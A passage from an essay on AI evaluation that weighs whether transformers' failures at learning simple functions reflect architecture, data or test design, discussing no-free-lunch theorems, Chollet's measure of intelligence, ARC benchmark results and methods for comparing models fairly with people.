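- If the architecture is at fault, a different network should succeed with the same data.
- If the data are at fault, the same network should succeed after training on a wider or more varied set.
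- If the objective is at fault, the same network should succeed when training also rewards something else, such as correct column totals in multiplication.
- If the encoding is at fault, the same function should become learnable when the numbers arrive in another form.
- If the test is at fault, the same trained model should succeed when the question takes another form.

The form of a test can greatly affect a model's score. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The model solved 77.1 per cent when it received the grids as text and 5.6 per cent when it received them as images.

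When a change fixes a failure, it shows that the change was sufficient, but not that it was necessary, as Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) stress in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. A failed fix rules out only the version tried. Some controls also change two things at once. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained models on polynomials of several degrees, one degree at a time, to see whether they would handle the degrees in between. The models partly forgot earlier degrees as training moved on, so the results could not separate generalisation from forgetting.

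In the table, an explanation is excluded if it cannot account for the failure by itself. This means that the failure either shrank or disappeared while the proposed cause stayed the same, or remained after the proposed cause changed.

| Case | Main controls | Excluded as the whole explanation | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying odd numbers after even ones | Shared weights; swapped digit code; training on all numbers | Architecture, data, encoding | A combination of the three |
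| New symbols in logic problems | Fixed symbol vectors; more symbols; copying heads | Architecture | Changes to the vectors in training; too few symbols |
| Steep lines | Wider training range; no final normalisation; other attention; other input and output maps; no attention at all | Final normalisation, exponential attention, linear encoding | Narrow training data; a weakness that other networks share |
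| Continuing curves | Differences as input; a window on nearby points | Training data, for part of the error | Architecture, encoding |
| Number pairs given to language models | Further training on functions; hints; one query or many | Architecture, for part of the error | Pretraining text, tokens, form of the prompt |
| Repeating a colour four times | Training with and without rules of length four | Architecture | Data combined with a weak inductive bias |
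| Four-digit multiplication | More layers; working that gradually disappears; an extra signal for column totals | Size, architecture, encoding | Training on answers alone |
| Parity on long strings | Recurrent networks; written steps | Data, encoding | A transformer that answers in a single pass |

Parity is the only case in which the transformer itself is probably the main cause of the failure, and a theorem supports the experiments there. The multiplication controls give the clearest evidence against blaming the architecture, since the same small network succeeded with the same encoding. For steep lines, many attempted repairs failed. Replacing the linear input and output maps with small networks, for example, raised the error on lines with coefficients up to 10 from 27.1 to 30.9. These failed repairs don't show that the transformer is at fault, however, because a network without attention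 also failed and training on a wider range greatly reduced the error.

Some tests may be too hard for any learner. In *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024) require that every basic element and operation in the test also occurs in training, so that only the combinations are new. Multiplying new pairs of four-digit numbers meets this condition, but logic problems with unfamiliar symbols do not. The condition is reasonable for comparing models, but it leaves out Marcus's question of whether a rule learned on some items extends to others.

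Ito and colleagues also point out that "length generalisation" covers two different problems. One is adding two longer numbers, which keeps the structure x₁ + x₂. The other is adding more numbers, as in x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which requires a second addition that uses the result of the first. A model could solve either problem and fail at the other.

### Why no learner suits every function

Even with perfect controls, no architecture would generalise well on every possible function. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty (T) or not (N) on each of three mornings. Before each breakfast, a learner uses the previous mornings' results to predict which it will be. Suppose one learner always predicts T, and another predicts T on the first morning and then whatever the result was the day before. Their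 mistakes in the eight possible histories are as follows.

| History | Always T | Same as yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |

Both learners make 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. All 128 possible learners do, because after any given past, T comes next in exactly half of the histories.

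Marcus's five-digit test works the same way. The training data fix the last digit for the 16 even numbers but leave it open for the 16 odd ones, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to complete the function. Copying is one of them, and always writing 0 is another. Across all of these completions, every learner gets the last digit right for an average of eight of the 16 odd numbers. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this result. If all possible functions count equally, every learner has the same average accuracy on inputs it has not seen.

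Nobody has to believe that all functions are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this assumption amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the past then carries no information about the future. David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the theorem, does not defend the assumption either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he uses it to show that success depends on how well a learner fits its world. In simplified form,

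expected accuracy = Σ P(f) · A(f)

where the sum runs over all functions f, P(f) is the probability that the world presents f, and A(f) is the learner's accuracy on it. The choice of architecture affects only A. A "general" architecture can therefore only be one that does well on the functions the world actually presents.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take their assumptions as a separate input. With least squares, for example, the user chooses the family of functions, such as straight lines. A transformer trained on lines instead learns the family from its training data, along with the range of the coefficients, which the experimenter may have chosen only for convenience.

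### The reply from simplicity

Real-world functions may have enough in common for one learner to suit most of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that these functions share a bias toward simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all n-digit binary strings have a program at least k digits shorter than the string, which is about one in 500,000 for k = 20. Almost every function in the no-free-lunch average is therefore a list of outputs without a pattern, whereas real data sets compress well.

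Neural networks seem to share this bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, including records of airline delays, into images and found that networks designed for photographs generalised on them. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas. Language models with random weights also gave higher probability to simple continuations, so part of the bias comes from the architecture and how its weights are initialised. Goldblum and colleagues think this helps explain why transformers have replaced specialised designs in many fields.

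Wolpert replies that such arguments assume a particular P rather than refute the theorem. He is right, but good evidence supports the assumption. A bigger difficulty is that a preference for simplicity does not single out the human answer. A very short program can compute parity, yet transformers have trouble learning it. The rule "copy the first four digits and write 0" is hardly longer than "copy all five". An architecture can be useful on a huge range of real problems and still generalise differently from people.

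### Fair comparison with people

People come to these tasks with instructions, paper and years of experience, while a small transformer starts from random weights. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that a person cannot set earlier knowledge aside for a test. When people are compared with language models, the imbalance is often in the procedure. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), people may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets no examples.

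Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, interprets such differences using a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does under particular constraints). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support. They evidently have the knowledge but lack the motor control to show it. A difference can also remain under a fairer test. Chimpanzees cannot produce speech sounds, so researchers taught one sign language, and he still did not master its grammar.

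Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer. Experimenters can give machines human limits, for example by passing images through a simulated retina. They can give people the limits of machines, such as a short list of permitted answers. When neither is possible, they can adapt the task separately for people and machines. All three would work for tests of function learning. A model could lose access to earlier examples, as people did when the points vanished from the graph. People could judge parity at a glance. A learner that predicts numbers poorly could choose among graphs instead. Said and Fischer used this method to find people who knew more than their predictions showed.

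After such adjustments, Firestone thought one difference was probably deep. Researchers had trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Funke and colleagues then trained a larger network that had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. It did well on the same set of problems with 28,000 examples, but with only 1,000 it again did worse on sameness than on spatial relations. Funke and colleagues regard even that comparison as unfair, because people have had a lifetime of visual practice.

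High accuracy can also be misleading. Another network that Funke and colleagues trained recognised closed outlines with 99.95 per cent accuracy, while people scored 88 per cent in a similar test. But when the thickness or colour of the lines changed, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance. In the experiment with coloured grids, Beger and colleagues also asked the models for the rule behind each answer. With text, o3 and two other models often relied on accidental patterns, such as the order of the numbers that stood for colours. With images, they often described the intended rule but drew the wrong grid. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with images.

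*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that researchers use the distinction almost exclusively to question language models' successes, and seldom their failures. Human performance also gets less scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability, which it calls "anthropofabulation". In function learning, for example, most people extrapolated the quadratic badly, which is easy to forget.

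### When the preparation is the finding

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that a network does not learn as people do if it needs 28,000 pictures and earlier training on photographs to judge sameness, however well it performs in the end. Firestone made this argument in a footnote, where he described the solution in an earlier paper by Funke and colleagues as inefficient brute force. The same objection could apply to the transformer's long practice for the car factory experiment.

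The reply is right that networks starting from random weights lack many of the biases that adults have. Those biases must come from somewhere else, but this doesn't show that the architecture can't acquire them. Adults bring earlier learning to the task, so a pretrained model is a fairer comparison. Earlier experience can speed up later learning in transformers too, as it did when GPT-2 learned a template task.

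The human counterpart of a transformer with random weights would be a newborn. The infants in Marcus's experiment come closest among the learners described here, but they had already heard months of speech. The sceptic's case is stronger on the quantity of training data, because large language models train on far more words than any child hears. But a child also sees, touches and acts, and there is no agreed way to compare the amount of that experience with an amount of text.

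## Whether such tests measure general intelligence

How much training a learner needs may matter more than its final performance. If one learner can judge sameness after six examples and another only after 28,000, most people would call the first more intelligent, even if both end up equally accurate. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it had. On this view, an easy task that is new to the learner is a better test of intelligence than a hard task it has practised.

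### Why skill is not enough

Chollet argues that developers can make a system more skilled at a task without making it more intelligent. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 using methods that were useful only for similar board games. They can also give the system more practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it. People have to learn chess to play it well, so skill in a person is good evidence of an ability to learn, but this inference fails for a machine that got its skill in another way.

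For a single task, Chollet's formula is roughly

score = skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

The last three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program that the learner's initial state already supplies. Experience is the relevant information in the training examples that is still new to the learner. Difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing given both the learner's initial state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

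Suppose two learners reach full skill on a task of difficulty 0.3, and both start with priors of 0.4. The first learns the remaining 0.6 from the examples the first time it sees them, so its score is 0.3/(0.4 + 0.6), or 0.3. The second has to see the same information several times, and each time adds to its experience. If its experience totals 2.6, its score is 0.3/(0.4 + 2.6), or 0.1. Chollet averages such scores over many tasks, weighted by how much we value each one.

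A task is difficult in Chollet's sense when the simplest rule that fits past examples predicts new ones poorly. In one of his examples, a learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 the label "true". The shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right.

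No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating scores. Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Most of what follows relies only on that weaker claim.

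### Passing and failing on simple functions

Marcus's identity test seems to fit Chollet's recommendation well, because the rule is trivial for people and only one digit of the problem is new. Marcus takes failure on such simple rules as a sign that a system lacks abstraction, the ability to represent a rule separately from the examples it was learned from.

Passing a test of this kind is very weak evidence of general intelligence. Least squares continues every straight line exactly from two points, and nobody would call it intelligent. Chollet writes that "Intelligence is not curve-fitting", and his formula leads to the same conclusion. For the points from 2x + 1, the shortest program that fits the examples is presumably also the one that works at 1,000, so the difficulty is zero and the learner scores zero however well it does.

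Random lines also break one of his rules for a good benchmark, which is to avoid tasks that anyone can generate in unlimited numbers. The unlimited supply makes functions convenient for studying inductive bias but a poor test of intelligence, because a model can be trained on so many of them. Garg and colleagues trained their transformer on 32 million.

Failing such a test doesn't prove much either. Most of the students in the bar-length experiment continued the quadratic badly, though they have general intelligence. Chollet notes that people cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or solve shape-packing puzzles in four dimensions. They are also very good at finding a short route through a set of points, but worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. An engineer could sensibly want a general machine to be as adaptable as a person and as reliable as a calculator,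 and so not excuse it for failing where people fail, but that standard measures dependability rather than intelligence.

A test can still be good evidence without being necessary or sufficient. Psychologists judge intelligence by many different tasks rather than a single item, relying on the well-established finding that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Function learning may also provide some evidence of broader ability in people, since those who found the rule behind the V-shaped function did better on exam questions that required applying course material to something new. There seems to be no comparable evidence for transformers.

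### When a known failure disappears

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (artificial general intelligence) makes a different case for taking simple failures seriously. Sotala gave several language models of early 2025 a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three board and asked for the shortest solution. They moved pieces diagonally, which the rules forbid, or lost track of them. GPT-4.5's answer gave 30 moves as the minimum, when 15 were enough. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, its answer named a suitable algorithm, and it then wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

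Sotala expects that a little training would fix every one of these failures. He is worried because the models' broad training had not already fixed them, which suggests that the models would also fail on the new problems that a general intelligence has to deal with. For the same reason, he says that later success on his examples would give him "zero evidence" of progress.

If failing a test counts against a model, passing it should count in the model's favour, but a pass is much weaker evidence once developers have trained on the test. Suppose a model is equally likely to be general or not, and that a general model passes a new test with probability 0.9 and any other model with probability 0.3. A pass then raises the probability that the model is general to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75, and a failure lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35), or 0.125. Once the test is public and developers have trained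 on it, both kinds of model pass almost every time, so a pass leaves the probability at about 0.5.

Sotala is right about his own published examples, but if models also stop failing on simple tests that nobody has published, he should change his conclusion.

### The record on new puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, as a test of this sort. Each task is a coloured-grid puzzle with a few example pairs and a new grid to transform. People wrote most of the tasks by hand, and the organisers keep some of them secret. The tasks require only basic notions that Chollet takes to be innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and symmetry. In 2019 he thought that no existing machine-learning method could make progress on them.

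*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score on the original test was 20 per cent in 2020 and only about 34 per cent in early 2024, although language models grew more than 10,000-fold over that period. Late in 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 reached 88 per cent. Estimates of the cost range from about $3,500 to $20,000 per task. The lower figure comes from *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that o3 succeeded through knowledge and massive search rather than intelligence.

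This objection had some merit. Chollet and colleagues found that the entries to the 2020 competition, most of which tried out huge numbers of candidate programs, had together solved 49 per cent of the secret tasks. They therefore made the second version, ARC-AGI-2, harder to solve by brute force. Each task was solved by at least two members of the public, although people solved only 66 per cent of the test grids they attempted. In May 2025, o3 scored 3 per cent, which Chollet and colleagues regard as no better than noise.

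By the end of 2026, four teams had passed 85 per cent in the public competition. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent the year before, and that all the winning programs can run offline. Beyond the competition, OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

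These results refute the claim that systems built on transformers cannot solve novel problems. Nobody had solved those mathematical problems before, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Much of what mathematicians do can also be described as searching through possibilities with the help of a lot of knowledge, so describing the systems that way is not a good reason to dismiss their results. If this objection counted against every success, no machine could pass any test.

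The cost argument has also weakened. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, puts the cost of human performance at $0.30 to $0.60 per task and concludes that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much. But it also lists a Google model that scored 84.7 per cent on the first version of ARC for $0.17 per task. Chollet's formula counts information rather than money, and nobody knows how much of a language model's training was relevant to these puzzles. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) notes that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were reportedly trained on the public ARC tasks.

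### What the record leaves open

The successes are much weaker evidence of how a bare transformer generalises, because the systems that achieved them also had written reasoning, tools and vast training. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, shows how much a model's surroundings can matter. It consists of small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calculates the score by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the system needs, then squaring the result. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and the system takes 100, the system gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent.

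On this test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software, which, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, lets a model keep notes as it plays. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own software. Both scores are real, but they measure the whole system, not the network inside it. They are consistent with small transformers' failures on steep lines and long strings of bits.

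Marcus responded to these results in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive and felt vindicated, because it had solved the games by writing itself a compact symbolic description of each one, and he had argued for years that AI needs such descriptions. He doesn't regard the score as proof of general intelligence, and says the main unknown is how robust this ability is. He has therefore moved from criticizing what neural networks lack to questioning how reliably they can use what they now have. Reliability is harder to test, because no single puzzle can establish it.

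*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, takes an intermediate position. It defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thought that also works in new situations, and treats it as a matter of degree. It points out that people aren't fully general either, since few could play seven-dimensional noughts and crosses in their heads. Language models then did badly on ARC and on block-stacking puzzles, and the post gave a 60 per cent chance that the next generation, with the help of a programming language, would solve 85 per cent of ARC. A later edit says that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on the block puzzles and that readers should take this as evidence of generality.

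A more specific argument, from the days of GPT-3, concerned how people respond to a puzzling new idea. They search for a way to make sense of it, and can search for longer if they need to. The argument was that a transformer might imitate this search only within the range of its training, and that its fixed number of layers limited how long it could search. It might also need many examples to add a new concept permanently to its weights, while a person needs only one good explanation. Written reasoning has largely removed the limit on search time, because the network runs again for each token it writes. Whether transformers can search beyond their training, and whether they can learn a concept permanently from few examples, are still open questions. Solving grid puzzles in a prompt does not test permanent learning.

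### A network that solves only hard puzzles

Researchers call an uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses "jagged" intelligence. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a clear example, a small GPT (a kind of transformer) trained only on the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, the player puts fifteen numbered tiles in order by sliding them around a four-by-four grid with one empty square.

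Bhatia wrote each solved puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop. The first 16 symbols give the starting board, and each later symbol names the tile that moves into the gap. A standard algorithm solved a million random boards to supply the training sentences, and the network learned to predict the next symbol.

It then solved 99.9 per cent of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 of them it made the same moves as the algorithm. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards, so it could not have memorised the answers. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 per cent.

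The cause is that random starting boards are so rarely close to solved. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million will probably contain none. Every solution passes through a nearly solved board just before the end, so the network had in a sense been trained on a million of them. But those boards resulted from a long series of moves, and the network never had to read one from the first 16 symbols. A person who can finish a puzzle recognises a nearly solved position whether they reached it themselves or were given it at the start.

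Small transformers showed the same weakness on steep lines. As in that case, it doesn't reveal a limit of the architecture, since training on easier boards might well remove it. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to measure intelligence. We expect a person who solves hard boards to solve easy ones, and tests for people depend on such expectations. This network does worst on rare boards, which happen to be the ones people find easiest. A score of 99.9 per cent on random boards would therefore mislead us about what it can do elsewhere.

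### Asking more than whether the answer is right

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Mitchell who replied to Marcus) recommends borrowing methods from the study of babies and animals, who can't tell us how they think. She sets out six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The first is to beware of our tendency to see human qualities in whatever we study. The second, which she considers perhaps the most important, is to look for other explanations of a success and design experiments to rule them out.

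Her main example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Members of an official inquiry believed the horse's abilities were real. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed. Bhatia's easy boards work like Pfungst's tests, because they distinguish knowing the goal from imitating solutions to typical puzzles.

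Mitchell also recommends varying the problems, examining how a system reaches its answers, separating competence from performance, and studying errors, including results that disappoint the researcher. In one experiment, she and Martha Lewis took puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and changed the order of the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models of the time did substantially worse. The experiment with coloured grids used a simpler version of ARC. When people produced the right grid, they also stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models.

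*PotARCin* tests whether models can use the rule behind each ARC task in five ways besides producing the right grid. A model has to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On 400 public tasks, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid 84 to 89 per cent of the time, but passed all five further tests on only about 38 to 58 per cent of tasks. On 50 new tasks, none of the five models tested exceeded 8 per cent.

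Beger and colleagues acknowledge that these large drops result partly from requiring a model to pass several tests at once. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. The models also mostly ran with little reasoning, and there was no formal study of how people would do.

When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the answer agreed with its own program only 21.1 per cent of the time on the public tasks. This figure is a poor measure of consistency, because a wrong answer is bound to disagree with a fully correct program. The more important finding is that the models made such mistakes at all after writing down the right rule.

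### What a valid test would need

Chollet's requirements and Mitchell's principles together rule out most existing tests of function learning. A valid test would use many kinds of task, all unknown to both the system and its developers, because a task known in advance measures preparation. Its designers would state what prior knowledge it assumes and limit how much practice each learner gets. People would have to take it under the same conditions, and other researchers would have to be able to replicate the result. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores shows how hard replication is. It also shows why a report should give separate scores for a model that answers directly, one that reasons in writing and one that uses tools.

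Such a test could still use functions. An experimenter could invent families of rules that no one has published, show people and models examples one at a time, and count how many each learner needs before it predicts new outputs to a fixed accuracy. This would measure speed of learning rather than final skill. For some rules, the simplest fit to the early examples should turn out to be wrong, since otherwise a curve-fitting program would do well. The learner should also have to use each rule in several ways, such as spotting an input-output pair that breaks it or finding an input that produces a given output.

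Even then, the test would need what psychologists call validity, which is evidence that the score predicts how well a learner does on quite different tasks. Researchers could collect this evidence by giving the test to many different models and comparing their scores with their performance on new real-world work. If the two were unrelated, the test would measure only how well models learn functions.
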